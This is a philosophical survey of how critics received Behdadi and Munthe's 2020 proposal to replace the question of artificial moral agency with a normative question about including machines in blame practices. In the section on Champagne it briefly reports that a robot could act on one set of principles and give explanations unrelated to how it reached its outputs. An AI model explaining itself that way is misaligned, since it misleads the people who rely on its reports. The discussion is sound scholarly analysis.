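# Reception and criticism of Behdadi and Munthe's normative approach to artificial moral agency

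## What Behdadi and Munthe proposed and how the paper has been cited

Artificial moral agency is the idea that a machine or computer program could do right or wrong, and so be open to praise or blame. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether this is a real possibility. For a long time the question was mainly a way to test theories of mind and action. It became practical as hospitals, banks, public authorities and armies began to hand decisions to systems that run without step-by-step human control.

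A moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong and may deserve praise or blame. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a moral patient. An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that is a moral agent.

Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. Whether someone is responsible depends on facts about her that make blame fitting, such as whether she knew what she was doing and could control it. Other people hold her responsible when they blame or praise her, demand reasons or expect an apology. Philosophers call these responsibility practices. A driver who scrapes a parked car at night and leaves unseen is responsible for the damage, although nobody holds him to account. Parents may scold a four-year-old for hitting his sister, mostly so that he learns, without thinking that he deserves blame as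 an adult would.

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Behdadi and Munthe, both at the University of Gothenburg, proposed that philosophers stop asking whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. They wanted them to ask instead how far people should include machines in practices, such as blame, that normally presuppose moral agency. They called this the normative approach because it concerns what people ought to do. Most of the paper reviews the older debate, and they base their proposal on the faults they find in it.

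### The two views in dispute

Behdadi and Munthe describe the debate over artificial moral agency as mostly between two views. The standard view is that a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, which means subjective experience, such as feeling pain. The functionalist view is that moral agency consists in behaving and reacting in the right ways, whatever the agent's inner experience. On the standard view, such behaviour is only a sign of moral agency.

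Their main representative of the standard view is Deborah Johnson, who in 2006 set out four conditions for moral agency:

1. The entity causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, made up of its own desires, beliefs and other mental states, which together give it a reason to act.
3. That internal state directly causes the event.
4. The event has some morally important effect.

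Behdadi and Munthe leave the last condition aside because it concerns only whether a particular act has moral weight. Johnson bases her case against machines on the second and third conditions. A factory robot that crushes a worker's hand causes a physical event with a serious effect, but on her view this is behavior rather than action because the robot had no desires or beliefs.

For the functionalist view they take Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who argued in 2004 for what they called a "mind-less morality". Their three conditions leave out inner experience altogether:

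- Interactivity: the entity interacts with its environment.
- Independence: it can change itself and its interactions without immediate influence from outside.
- Adaptability: it can change how it does this in the light of how its interactions turn out.

Floridi and Sanders called the middle condition "autonomy". Behdadi and Munthe renamed it because philosophers mean far more by that word than engineers do. Engineers who call a weapon autonomous usually mean only that no human controls it directly.

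A spam filter that updates itself overnight, and revises its own rules when users move messages out of the junk folder, would arguably meet all three conditions for being an agent. According to the summary of Floridi and Sanders in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, a moral agent must also be capable of actions that cause good or evil. A filter that hides a hospital's warning from a patient might meet that condition too.

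Many readers will find this too easy. Floridi and Sanders answer by appealing to the level of abstraction, the degree of detail at which one describes a thing. A detailed description of an adult human yields criteria that only humans meet. A coarser description keeps the structure of human agency but drops the human particulars, so some software fits it. They think the coarser level is better, partly because nobody can directly observe another's mind to check for the states that the standard view requires.

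Johnson also made an argument that does not depend on consciousness. She wrote that however independently computers come to behave, they will remain products of human decisions, and any purposes they have will come from their designers. Behdadi and Munthe call this the independence argument and think it weaker than it looks. Thomas Powers pointed out in 2013 that parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, so a rule that disqualifies anything shaped by others would disqualify people. Floridi and Sanders added that much software has no single designer whose intentions it could carry out, because teams write it, partly with automated tools and bought-in components of uncertain origin, and it keeps changing in use. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that it will be hard to devise a test of independence that admits humans but excludes every possible machine. They allow that a sceptic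 could tie independence to a kind of moral competence that humans could acquire more easily than machines, but they regard it as an open question whether anyone can describe such a competence convincingly.

### The argument for changing the question

Behdadi and Munthe begin with consciousness, whose importance they think the debate has overstated. They find two main reasons why authors require it. Some hold that competent moral judgement needs feeling, such as compassion or a conscious grasp of what matters. Others hold that blame is pointless unless its target can feel shame or remorse. In both cases consciousness is required for the sake of something else, either moral competence or responsibility. Behdadi and Munthe reply that one can understand these other features as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in suitable ways to suitable circumstances. On Johnson's account, rationality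 consists of forming goals, gathering facts, weighing them and carrying out a decision. Share-trading programs and the Go-playing system AlphaGo seem able to do this within their narrow domains.

Duncan Purves and colleagues argued in 2015 that a robot whose decisions matched the best human ones would still not make them for the right reasons. Behdadi and Munthe reply that assuming a machine could never have practical wisdom begs the question, but they concede that it is harder to dismiss the argument that dispositions fall short of real moral competence. They also doubt the common assumption that very advanced machines could not be conscious. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) discusses consciousness at much greater length and does not rely on their paper for its argument. It argues that an entity with no inner experience could still act intentionally, possess moral concepts,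 and understand and respond to moral reasons. Semler aims to shift the burden of proof onto those who say that consciousness is necessary, rather than to prove that it is not.

The next fault is that participants do not share a concept of moral agency, and they disagree most clearly about how it relates to responsibility. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson held in 2007 that a machine need only do what morality requires and cite an acceptable principle in its defence. Such a machine can do right or wrong, and so counts as a moral agent in Behdadi and Munthe's sense, although the Andersons would not hold it responsible. Floridi and Sanders allow that a machine can be a source of evil without being a fit target of blame. Other authors assume that nothing is a moral agent unless it can be responsible. Mark Coeckelbergh and Bernd Carsten Stahl have defended a version of responsibility that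 does not require moral agency, in which a machine can count as responsible if treating it that way serves social goals. The difference between being responsible and being held responsible matters a good deal here. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve blame will look for facts about the machine, while someone who justifies blame by its results will look at what blaming the machine achieves, so the two can argue about "responsible machines" while answering different questions.

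Behdadi and Munthe think that new terms such as quasi-responsibility, surrogate agency and virtual moral responsibility have made matters worse. They suspect that many positions conflict much less than their defenders believe.

Later work supports the charge of confusion. Semler calls moral agency a slippery concept and finds the same variety among philosophers who were not writing about machines. Vinit Haksar defined moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, while Gary Watson defined them as those who can act competently in moral matters. A person might meet one definition but not the other. Still, an author can avoid this confusion by stating a definition and keeping to it, as Semler does, so confusion alone is a weak reason for abandoning the question. Behdadi and Munthe also need to argue that the answer would make little practical difference even if everyone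 used the words in the same way.

They find it in a 2010 proposal by Linda Johansson. Johansson accepted that moral agency may require desires, beliefs and perhaps consciousness. But people have no direct access to one another's minds, so they ascribe such states from what they observe. She argued that if a machine shows the features that normally lead people to ascribe these states, people should treat it as if it had them. Behdadi and Munthe discuss several readings of this "as if" argument and prefer the most cautious, in which Johansson makes only a point about practice and takes no position on what consciousness is.

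Suppose a functionalist and a defender of the standard view meet a machine that behaves just like a morally competent person. The functionalist says it is a moral agent, while the other says nobody can know, because nobody can observe its experience. If both accept the "as if" argument, they will treat the machine the same way despite their disagreement. The argument also weakens the functionalists' case for reforming the concept of moral agency, because people can keep the old concept, which requires consciousness, and still deal with machines on the basis of behaviour.

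Behdadi and Munthe also argue on ethical grounds that if people must risk a mistake, they should risk treating some non-agents as moral agents rather than excluding a real one.

This step is important to the argument, but a defender of the standard view need not grant it. People rely on behaviour when they ascribe minds to one another, but they also know that other people have bodies and brains like their own. With a machine, they may know instead that its builders trained it to produce that very behaviour, and could fairly count this as evidence against taking the behaviour at face value. The precautionary argument also has drawbacks. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, describes two while discussing similar behaviour-based proposals by John Danaher and Coeckelbergh, rather than in reply to Behdadi and Munthe. People may spend resources on things that can give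 nothing back, and someone may build a machine that imitates pain in order to lure in and harm a kind stranger. A firm might similarly fake agency by giving its product a convincing show of remorse so that people blame the product instead of the firm. Weighing such drawbacks against the risk of excluding a real agent is still an ethical task, as Behdadi and Munthe would agree.

### The replacement question

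Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to stop searching for the conditions for moral agency and ask instead "how and to what extent artificial entities should be incorporated into" the practices in which people ordinarily treat participants as responsible moral agents.

A program that ranks patients in an emergency department might rank a man with a heart attack too low. A philosopher asking the old question would try to find out whether the program had beliefs about him, or whether it was independent enough of its makers to count as the source of the error. The new question is whether the staff should demand reasons from the program and accept its answer as a justification, and whether they should assign it any of the blame or only correct it, as they would a faulty instrument. This question allows for degrees, since a hospital might include the program in the practice of giving reasons but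 exclude it from blame.

Behdadi and Munthe argue that three considerations should guide the answer for a machine that can learn and develop: the value of its task, the harm it might do to others, and the wider social effects of letting it share responsibility with people more closely. For the ranking program, that would mean asking how many patients it helps, how much harm its errors do, and whether doctors would grow careless once some of the responsibility had passed to it. These considerations can conflict. A military system, for example, may be valuable only if it has a degree of independence that makes it dangerous. Behdadi and Munthe offer no rule for such cases, and they describe this part of the paper as a brief sketch of themes for research.

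John Sullins suggested in 2006 that people think of robots as they do working dogs, which are trained for particular jobs and whose agency people recognise as far as the training warrants. Behdadi and Munthe consider children a better model for very advanced machines. Adults give a child responsibility in stages as it grows up, and might do the same for a machine that learned from similar stimuli and moved far from its original design. Behdadi and Munthe also see Sven Nyholm as already working in this way, since he had proposed that machines working alongside people share agency and responsibility with them. Moral theories commonly assume that moral agents are also moral patients, so people who treat machines as partners in responsibility may also have to ask whether they can wrong those machines.

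The "as if" argument, the independence argument and every feature that either camp has proposed can still be used in ethical argument. A philosopher may still hold that only a conscious being should be open to blame, but must then defend this as a requirement for taking part in a practice. They might argue that blame is cruel or useless without the capacity for remorse, or that only conscious beings can deserve it. Appealing to the definition of "moral agent" would no longer settle anything, and Behdadi and Munthe think that the whole discussion can proceed without the term. They recognise that ethical criteria bring problems of their own, above all the demarcation problem, the difficulty of finding a criterion that excludes the machines it should without also excluding humans who should be included.

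### How other authors have used the paper

Four works that cite the paper, published between 2020 and 2025, show some of the ways other authors have used it. The sample is too small to estimate how common each use is.

Two of them use the paper as a survey of the debate and do not respond to its proposal. Kocarev and Koteska (2020), in *Digital me ontology and ethics*, repeat its account of the standard view while describing a "digital me", a learning program that represents an individual person and could outlive them. They then set a threshold at which such a program would have some rudimentary consciousness, free will and intentionality. These are close to the conditions of the standard view, so Kocarev and Koteska continue the inquiry that Behdadi and Munthe wanted to end. Semler cites the paper in an introduction, as a pointer to the debate on artificial moral agency, and also goes on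 to investigate what moral agency requires.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) cite the paper for a different purpose in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 articles on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In a passage on why researchers took up the subject, they credit Behdadi and Munthe with the observation that wider use and growing autonomy make it more urgent to assess whether machines are moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe's emphasis was different. They wrote that it was becoming more pressing to decide how far people should view and treat machines as moral agents, and the difference between assessing a status and deciding on a treatment is central to their paper.

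Of the four, only Gogoshin discusses the proposal itself. Gogoshin refers readers to the paper for the state of the debate and reports both its claim that the debate is confused and its recommendation. Gogoshin is also the only one to use the paper as evidence of that confusion, but then takes a different approach, starting from existing responsibility practices and working out what sort of agent they require. None of the four adopts the replacement question.

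The older framing has survived. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on large language models, sorts the literature on moral agency into two camps. Accommodating views hold that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have the relevant capacities, and sceptical views hold that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. This division is close to the one Behdadi and Munthe had hoped to leave behind six years earlier, though the passage is not a reply to them.

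## The objection that the approach still needs an account of moral agency

Critics have objected that Behdadi and Munthe cannot set aside the question of moral agency, because deciding how far to include a machine in practices of blame requires some view of what kind of thing it is. The philosophers Fabio Tollon and Jen Semler have put versions of this objection to them directly.

### Agents and tools

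In an essay, Tollon welcomes Behdadi and Munthe's proposal that people work out how they should share responsibility with machines. But Tollon objects that people cannot divide responsibility until they know which of the entities involved are agents and which are only tools.

An example in Stenseke's Lund thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), shows the difficulty, though Stenseke is not discussing the normative approach there. Programmers set a driverless car to hit as few people as possible. With two pedestrians ahead and one in the next lane, it swerves and hits the one. Stenseke thinks it misguided to blame the car, which only carries out someone else's decision, and suggests that the programmers or the user may be responsible instead. If so, an inquiry that gave the car a third of the blame would give those people a third less than they deserve.

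Tollon also offers a reply, which is to ask first why and when the concept of agency matters and then set its requirements accordingly. Suppose it matters after the crash because the pedestrian's family want an explanation. The requirement might then be that the car can correctly explain why it swerved. If it matters because someone has to pay compensation, a correct explanation is not enough, and the requirement might be that the owner has insured the car or that the car can somehow hold money of its own.

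This reply still puts the practical question first, as Behdadi and Munthe do, but it requires the concept of moral agency, which they hoped to do without. It could also leave people with several concepts of agency, one for each purpose. Behdadi and Munthe complained that the debate already had too many, although concepts do less damage when everyone knows what each one is for.

### Whether disagreement is a reason to stop

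Semler (2025), in the Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes Behdadi and Munthe's complaint that participants in the debate may not be discussing the same thing, and agrees that the literature is a mess. But Semler thinks philosophers shouldn't give up on a unified definition. Semler argues that moral agency is an important concept because it picks out the entities that have the role of moral actors in a community, and that disagreement about its conditions shows only that philosophers have more work to do.

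Semler sorts the literature by how it treats moral agency. Some authors use "artificial moral agent" for any machine that operates where moral questions arise, without meaning that it is a moral agent in the philosophical sense. Others, including Floridi and Sanders, redefine moral agency so that machines can qualify. Most keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it. Once readers know which approach an author is taking, some apparent disagreements disappear and others become easier to state. This kind of confusion therefore seems possible to clear up, and Semler's point is a good answer to anyone who would drop the question because of it.

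Behdadi and Munthe had another reason, however, which was that if their "as if" argument is right, the answer to the old question would make little practical difference. The rest of Semler's thesis is some evidence against this. Semler concludes that existing AI systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and argues from this that handing moral decisions to them is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. A hospital that accepted the argument would stop letting a program decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, however good the program's record.

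Behdadi and Munthe could reply that the conclusion about the hospital depends on both the machine's lack of agency and the premise that such decisions ought to be someone's actions. The second premise is a claim about how people should run a practice, and a patient who cared only about surviving might reject it. Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to debate premises of this sort openly. But the hospital would still need Semler's other premise, that the machine lacks agency, which comes from work on what agency is.

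Semler also considers whether the category of moral agent is worth keeping if only the underlying capacities matter. Semler is replying to an imagined sceptic, but the reply also applies to Behdadi and Munthe's claim that the discussion can proceed without the term "moral agent". Semler argues that capacities may matter in combination even when none of them is enough alone. For instance, an entity that understands moral reasons may not be responsible unless it can also act on them. That seems right, but people can require a combination of capacities without having a name for it. Semler also argues that the label gives people a single way of thinking about very dissimilar entities, and losing that would matter more.

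### Whether the approach is relationist

Semler also criticizes the normative approach as similar in spirit to the relationist view that an entity's moral standing depends on its relations with others and not on its own capacities. Semler sees the same similarity in Nyholm's idea of shared agency, and gives several reasons for being wary of such approaches.

Accounts based on relationships do badly with unfamiliar entities. Elsewhere in the thesis, Semler imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people but whose inner workings scientists do not yet understand. Nobody has an established relationship with TJ, so people would fall back on intuition, which is easily swayed. A cute or human-looking machine would do better than a plain one, and companies have an incentive to build such machines because they want people to use them. Semler adds that members of oppressed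 groups were once excluded from the moral community because those already in it thought them incapable of the right relationships.

The next objection is that relationships need explaining. People increasingly keep pigs as pets, and many now assign pigs a higher moral status than they used to. A relationist might say that these new relationships raised pigs' moral status. Semler argues that people can form such relationships because pigs are intelligent, can learn, and perhaps have some social and emotional competence. Owners notice these traits by living with a pig, which already had them.

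People can also be wrong about a relationship. Someone on the telephone may start to feel a bond with the voice they hear, then learn that it is automated and stop believing that it has any moral status. Semler takes this to show that the underlying properties mattered from the start. The example works well for a recorded message but less well for a program that can follow a conversation and reply, because whether something automated could have the relevant capacities is the question in dispute.

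Both examples, like most relationist writing, concern moral status, or who can be wronged. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) ask who or what deserves moral consideration, and contrast their approach with older ones that rely on properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership. Semler acknowledges that someone could be a relationist about moral patients and still judge moral agents by their capacities.

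The comparison with Behdadi and Munthe is weaker still. They ask how people *should* include machines, and the answer may go against the relationships that people already have. If the residents of a care home grew fond of a robot that apologises whenever it spills their tea, their fondness would count towards the robot's being a moral agent on the relationist view as Semler describes it. Behdadi and Munthe would ask whether the staff ought to accept its apologies, and one reason against might be that the residents would then stop complaining to the manufacturer. They list the effect of machines on human relationships among the things that need study, so they treat attachments as something to evaluate. They would need to find out what TJ could do, but they would not need any history with it.

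Semler's worry about manipulation applies in a different way to the "as if" argument, because a company could fake the behaviour that the argument relies on. But the argument would have this problem even if nobody had any relationship with the machine.

### Facts about machines and definitions of agency

Another of Semler's arguments applies better to Behdadi and Munthe, although Semler directs it at others. Joanna Bryson holds that fitting AI into our moral systems is a matter of normative rather than descriptive ethics, and Johnson and Miller hold that the moral status of computer systems is not a matter of truth. On views like these, people decide who belongs to the moral community instead of discovering it. Semler replies that existing members should not be free to decide however they like. Any plausible version of this view must be consistent, and people already have grounds for treating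 one another as moral agents, so it would be arbitrary to exclude a machine that met the same criteria. Even those who think that membership is a decision therefore need to consider a candidate's capacities to decide in a principled way.

Behdadi and Munthe also treat inclusion as a decision. Suppose a bank holds its loan officers to account because they can explain their decisions, understand complaints and correct themselves. It then installs a program that can do all of this equally well, but exempts the program from answering to customers because that would be expensive. Behdadi and Munthe's three considerations might favour this exemption if the program's work is valuable enough. To object that the exemption is arbitrary, they would have to add a requirement to treat like cases alike, and applying it would mean comparing what the officers and the program can do.

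Behdadi and Munthe can easily add an appeal to capacities, because they never ruled out such appeals in ethical argument. So they accept that their approach needs facts about what a machine can do, but they deny that it needs a prior definition of moral agency. Semler's argument about consistency does not show that it needs such a definition.

In criminal law, a legislature can set a minimum age for prosecution without settling what a moral agent is. It needs facts about children, such as when they come to understand that an act is seriously wrong and how well they can control themselves. It also has to consider what prosecution does to a child. Its members could vote for the same age while holding quite different theories of moral agency.

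A critic can further ask why the legislature looked at understanding and self-control rather than height. Presumably its members had some idea of what makes punishment fair. Similarly, anyone who uses the normative approach must say which facts about a machine bear on blame, which requires at least a rough account of what blame is for or when someone deserves it. Semler could fairly say that this is already an account of moral agency.

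The two sides then differ mainly on whether people need one account of moral agency or several. Behdadi and Munthe can let the requirements vary, so that a machine might qualify for giving reasons but not for blame. Semler wants a unified concept, but also separates agents that can act wrongly from agents that can be responsible, which brings Semler's view closer to theirs.

Behdadi later defined moral agency as the competence to take part in moral responsibility practices, in *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, a December 2023 thesis that includes the 2020 paper. The definition takes its content from those practices, so nobody could apply it without first studying what blaming or demanding reasons involves. Behdadi also still maintains that whether to attribute moral agency to animals and machines is a question about what people ought to do. The definition may look like a retreat from that position,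 since whether a dog or a chatbot has some competence sounds like a question of fact. In *A Practice‐Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* (2021), Behdadi had already acknowledged that one may question the practice-focused approach itself, and that people would then have to ask how they should conceive of, use and evaluate any standard of moral agency.

### The demarcation problem

Behdadi and Munthe raised a related difficulty themselves, the demarcation problem. A criterion that excludes machines may also exclude humans who should count as moral agents, and one broad enough to include all of those humans may also include machines that there is no ethical reason to include. They compare this to a familiar problem about animals, where someone who says that only rational beings matter morally has to explain why babies matter.

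Suppose people decide to blame only those who can feel remorse. This probably excludes an insurance company's chatbot, but it may also exclude some adults with psychopathy, whom most people would want to hold accountable for fraud. Suppose they decide instead to blame anyone who can explain a decision and change course after criticism. This includes those adults, but it may also include the chatbot, even if blaming it only helps the company avoid paying claims.

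Behdadi and Munthe say they are unsure how serious the problem is. They allow that there might be sound ethical reasons for excluding some people who are now held responsible. But on theories that tie moral agency closely to moral patiency, excluding someone from blame might also cast doubt on whether others can wrong them, which would be far more serious.

Critics may object that saying a criterion excludes the wrong humans requires some idea of which humans it should include, and that this idea is an unstated view of moral agency. But people can be confident about cases before they have a definition. They can see that it would be insulting to stop holding a competent adult responsible because she has an unusual emotional life, and then reject any criterion that implies they should. This is an ethical judgement of the kind the normative approach calls for.

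Those who want a definition first have the same problem. Semler says any plausible conception of moral agency must count typical adult humans as the clearest case, which also tests definitions against prior judgements. Stenseke describes psychological research suggesting that people often reach moral judgements by gut reaction and find the reasons afterwards, and that they have poor access to their own mental processes. If moral agency required a demanding form of free and rational deliberation, many adults might not qualify. Stenseke asks whether philosophers should then adopt a less demanding standard, or whether it was a mistake to analyse moral agency through capacities at all.

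Unlike a list of capacities, the normative approach allows for the fact that people sometimes include one another in moral practices for reasons other than present ability. Parents hold a teenager to a promise partly so that she will become someone who keeps promises, and a family may go on expecting apologies from a grandfather with early dementia because stopping would humiliate him. These reasons might not extend to a chatbot, in which case people could treat it differently from a human with similar abilities, but they would have to show that the reasons don't apply. Semler rejects "being human" as a criterion unless someone can justify it, and it is fair to require a justification here too. A machine that learned to keep its word because people held it to its promises would have the same claim to inclusion as the teenager, or a similar one.

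### Continuing work on the conditions

Philosophers have gone on looking for the conditions of moral agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, do not cite Behdadi and Munthe, and they pursue the kind of question that the 2020 paper wanted to retire. They distinguish three levels of agency:

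- Basic agency is the capacity to pursue goals while responding to one's surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards food has it.
- Autonomous agency also requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and being able to reflect on one's values and revise them.
- Moral agency requires that an agent can guide its behaviour by moral requirements, and others can hold it responsible for meeting them.

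They argue that the AI systems of the time lacked even basic agency, because those systems pursued objectives that people had set and could not adapt as living things do. They allow that a future machine without consciousness might count as a limited moral agent if it could weigh moral considerations across many new situations.

Formosa and colleagues start their account of basic agency from the same three conditions that Floridi and Sanders thought some software could meet. But they read the conditions more strictly and connect them with having a body and goals of one's own, so they think that even large language models do not meet them. Behdadi and Munthe could cite this disagreement as more of the confusion they complained of. Semler could answer that the source of the disagreement is now clear, and that philosophers can argue about whether agency needs a body.

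Formosa and colleagues also distinguish what a machine is from how people should treat it. They suggest that a machine without consciousness could be a limited moral agent without being a moral patient. They accept that people might have precautionary or practical reasons to treat it as a patient, but insist that these reasons would not make it one. In *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency*, Stenseke wants a single theory that covers both questions and would help to explain whether a human, animal or machine "is or ought to be" a moral agent.

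## The objection that practices alone cannot make a machine responsible

Suppose a hospital followed Behdadi and Munthe's advice, weighed the benefits and drawbacks, and decided that its staff should blame the program that ranks patients in its queue when it ranked a patient wrongly. A critic could think the decision sensible and still say that the program was not responsible for anything. According to this objection, including a machine in a practice changes how people behave towards it but does not make their blame fitting.

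The objection is strong if people hold someone responsible because she is already responsible. But many philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, have thought that being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible.

### Strawson and mistaken practices

Philosophers before Strawson usually tried to settle whether blame was justified by asking whether people had free will, that is, whether they could ever have acted differently. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), Strawson started from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt. Behdadi explains in the 2021 paper on animals that these attitudes respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that someone's conduct shows. A bus passenger would resent a neighbour who stamped on her foot, but not one who stepped on it by accident when the bus braked, even if the pain was the same.

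People suspend these attitudes in two ways. They excuse a responsible person for a particular act, for instance because he did not know what he was doing. They entirely exempt someone, such as a small child, who cannot yet take part in the exchange of blame and explanation.

Strawson thought that reactive attitudes were an inevitable part of human life, and that people would have to decide whom to hold responsible whatever philosophers concluded about free will. Behdadi and Munthe similarly set aside a theoretical question because a practical one remains. According to Gogoshin, however, Strawson accepted that blame regulates behaviour but thought that an account based only on its effects would undermine what blame expresses and its roots in beliefs about desert, the idea that wrongdoers merit blame whether or not it does any good. A follower of Strawson could object that none of Behdadi and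 Munthe's three considerations concerns what the machine's conduct expressed.

Another worry is that practices can be mistaken. If practices alone settled who is responsible, then in a village where adults sincerely resented two-year-olds for crying at night and punished them for it, the children would be responsible, which is absurd. Strawson's followers can reply that the villagers are misapplying their own practice if they exempt other people who cannot understand what is asked of them. But the villagers might exempt nobody. Anyone who still wants to call them wrong needs a view about when blame is fitting, and cannot get it from a description of what the villagers do.

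Strawson is therefore more plausibly read as saying that responsible agents are *fitting* targets of reactive attitudes because they have some capacity, such as being able to understand and meet other people's demands. This reading deals with the village example, but it also means that someone has to find out whether a machine has the capacity.

### The exchange between Tigard and Champagne

In 2021 Daniel Tigard and Marc Champagne debated whether a Strawsonian account could cover machines. None of their three papers cites Behdadi and Munthe, but much of the debate also applies to the normative approach.

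In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) used David Shoemaker's theory, which divides responsibility into three kinds. Gogoshin summarises them as attributability, which concerns an agent's character; answerability, which concerns its judgements about what to do; and accountability, which concerns its regard for others. Tigard suggests that a machine could be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a program that can explain why it refused a loan might be answerable for the refusal without being accountable for it. This is close to Behdadi and Munthe's idea that people could include a machine in some responsibility practices but not others.

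Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, replied that such notions are acceptable only after philosophers have dealt with the metaphysical questions. Tigard had placed two views at opposite ends of a spectrum, one on which people's responses determine who is responsible and one on which responsibility is an objective property. Champagne thinks this misdescribes their relationship, because people who blame someone normally believe that she really is responsible and expect the facts to support them. A killer becomes a murderer when he commits the murder, even if nobody has called him one yet.

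Champagne imagines that officials in China arrest an innocent tourist for spying and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. The tourist says he doesn't know, but a spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame the tourist, but their blame cannot give him the knowledge he lacks. Champagne argues that robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, even if they answer questions exactly as a person would.

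This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that enough blame makes its target blameworthy. Strawson's followers need not think so. They can say that the viewers blame the tourist because they believe he is hiding something, and that the viewers' practice would excuse him if they knew the truth. The tourist is also plainly a moral agent whom people have wrongly accused, while the dispute about robots is whether they could be moral agents at all. Champagne's premise that robots lack the relevant mental states comes from earlier work, and the story does not support it.

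Another of his examples is a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years before officials found that she had no nursing degree. There was no evidence that she had done the job badly, but people still cared that she was not a real nurse. However, she lacked a qualification, which is something institutions grant. A Strawsonian could equally use the case to show that some statuses depend on a practice and that people can still be mistaken about who has them.

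Champagne also says that treating a thing "as if" it had beliefs may be useful but leaves the hard questions unanswered. This criticism applies to the "as if" argument that Behdadi and Munthe took from Johansson. They would agree that the argument leaves the metaphysical questions unanswered, since they think people can decide how to treat machines without answering them. Champagne therefore needs to show that leaving them open does some harm.

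His discussion of robots that explain themselves comes closest. He cites roboticists who found that the components of a robot that most increase people's trust need not be the ones that most help it perform its task. A robot could therefore act on one set of principles and report another. If the hospital's ranking program worked like this, a doctor who asked why it had ranked a patient low might get a persuasive answer unrelated to how it produced the ranking. This is a practical reason to look inside the machine before accepting its explanations, and Behdadi and Munthe could agree. Gogoshin and Behdadi both point out that humans have a milder form of the same problem.

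Much of the rest of Champagne's case is a prediction about what people will accept. He thinks that human culture has cared about what things really are for too long to stop, and that trials of robots would look even more absurd than medieval trials of inanimate objects. This does not show what people ought to accept, but Behdadi and Munthe should take it seriously, because blame that everyone regards as a pretence is unlikely to do much good.

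Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, answered that the spectrum was only an analytic tool and that few theorists hold either extreme. Champagne had said that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person is and was guilty, and Tigard thought this sounded as if the verdict created the guilt. He also argued that Strawson's enormous influence shows that the objective view can be dislodged. Neither point weakens Champagne's argument much. Champagne had assumed that the jury conducted a proper inquiry, so he probably meant that its verdict discovers guilt. Strawson has influenced philosophers, while Champagne was writing about people in general.

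Tigard mainly replies that moral attitudes come first and can adapt to new cases, so responsibility is found primarily in the moral community, which now includes artificial agents. But he concedes that AI systems are not similar enough in kind to humans to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. This concession is important because it means facts about machines limit the sorts of responsibility people can give them. He and Champagne disagree about how much is left for practices to decide.

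### Gogoshin on what blame and praise track

Gogoshin also starts from Strawson but reaches a conclusion more favourable to machines.

The argument starts from the claim that people's responsibility practices track behaviour. People cannot observe one another's motives, and they seldom ask about the motives behind good conduct. Someone who helps a stranger to impress bystanders gets the same thanks as someone who cares about the stranger. When people ask a wrongdoer for his reasons, his answer may be unreliable.

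Gogoshin also argues that the practices shape behaviour more directly than they shape motives. A man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. The resentment gives him a reason to apologise and, because it is unpleasant, a reason not to do it again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend found out, so the resentment is not what made it wrong. The man may learn only to avoid his friends' anger. Gogoshin compares this to conditioning, and thinks that fear of disapproval can even distract people from the moral reasons.

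Gogoshin concludes that the practices require only the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms. This is less demanding than moral autonomy, which means acting for the moral reasons themselves. A robot that reliably followed moral rules, if anyone could build one, would therefore have the required capacity and be morally responsible. It would not need to feel disapproval, because its design would keep it following the rules, as disapproval does with people.

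A defender of the standard view may want to require moral autonomy for responsibility. Gogoshin replies that this would exclude many people whom everyone now treats as responsible. Autonomy probably depends on upbringing, education and other advantages that not everyone has, and nobody can check from outside whether a person has achieved it. Gogoshin adds that a society mainly needs its members to follow certain rules, which robots could do.

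The argument is weakest where it moves from what people can observe to what they care about. People may judge motives by behaviour and still be judging motives, just as a doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever is diagnosing the infection. If the man in the bar had stayed because another customer had collapsed, his friend would stop resenting him on learning this, even though he had broken the same promise. Gogoshin accepts that people care about motives and sometimes ask about them, but holds that their practices are too insensitive to track motives well. That may be a reason to blame more carefully, but it does not show that motives are irrelevant to whether someone is responsible.

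Gogoshin also has to say that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity for responsibility. This is awkward for an account that begins from existing practices, because habitual offenders are among the people those practices blame most.

A robot also cannot feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming it may leave the injured person with what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum". Gogoshin answers that an agent can be responsible even when it is not appropriate to blame it actively, and that people already fail to get the response they want from some wrongdoers, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin suggests that social institutions could take on some obligations for wrongdoers who cannot meet them, help the people they have wronged, and do the same where robots are involved. But this would not make it fitting to resent the robot. Gogoshin accepts that robots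 are unlikely to meet all the demands people make when they hold one another to account, and would rather reduce blame based on what wrongdoers deserve and keep the kinds that improve future conduct.

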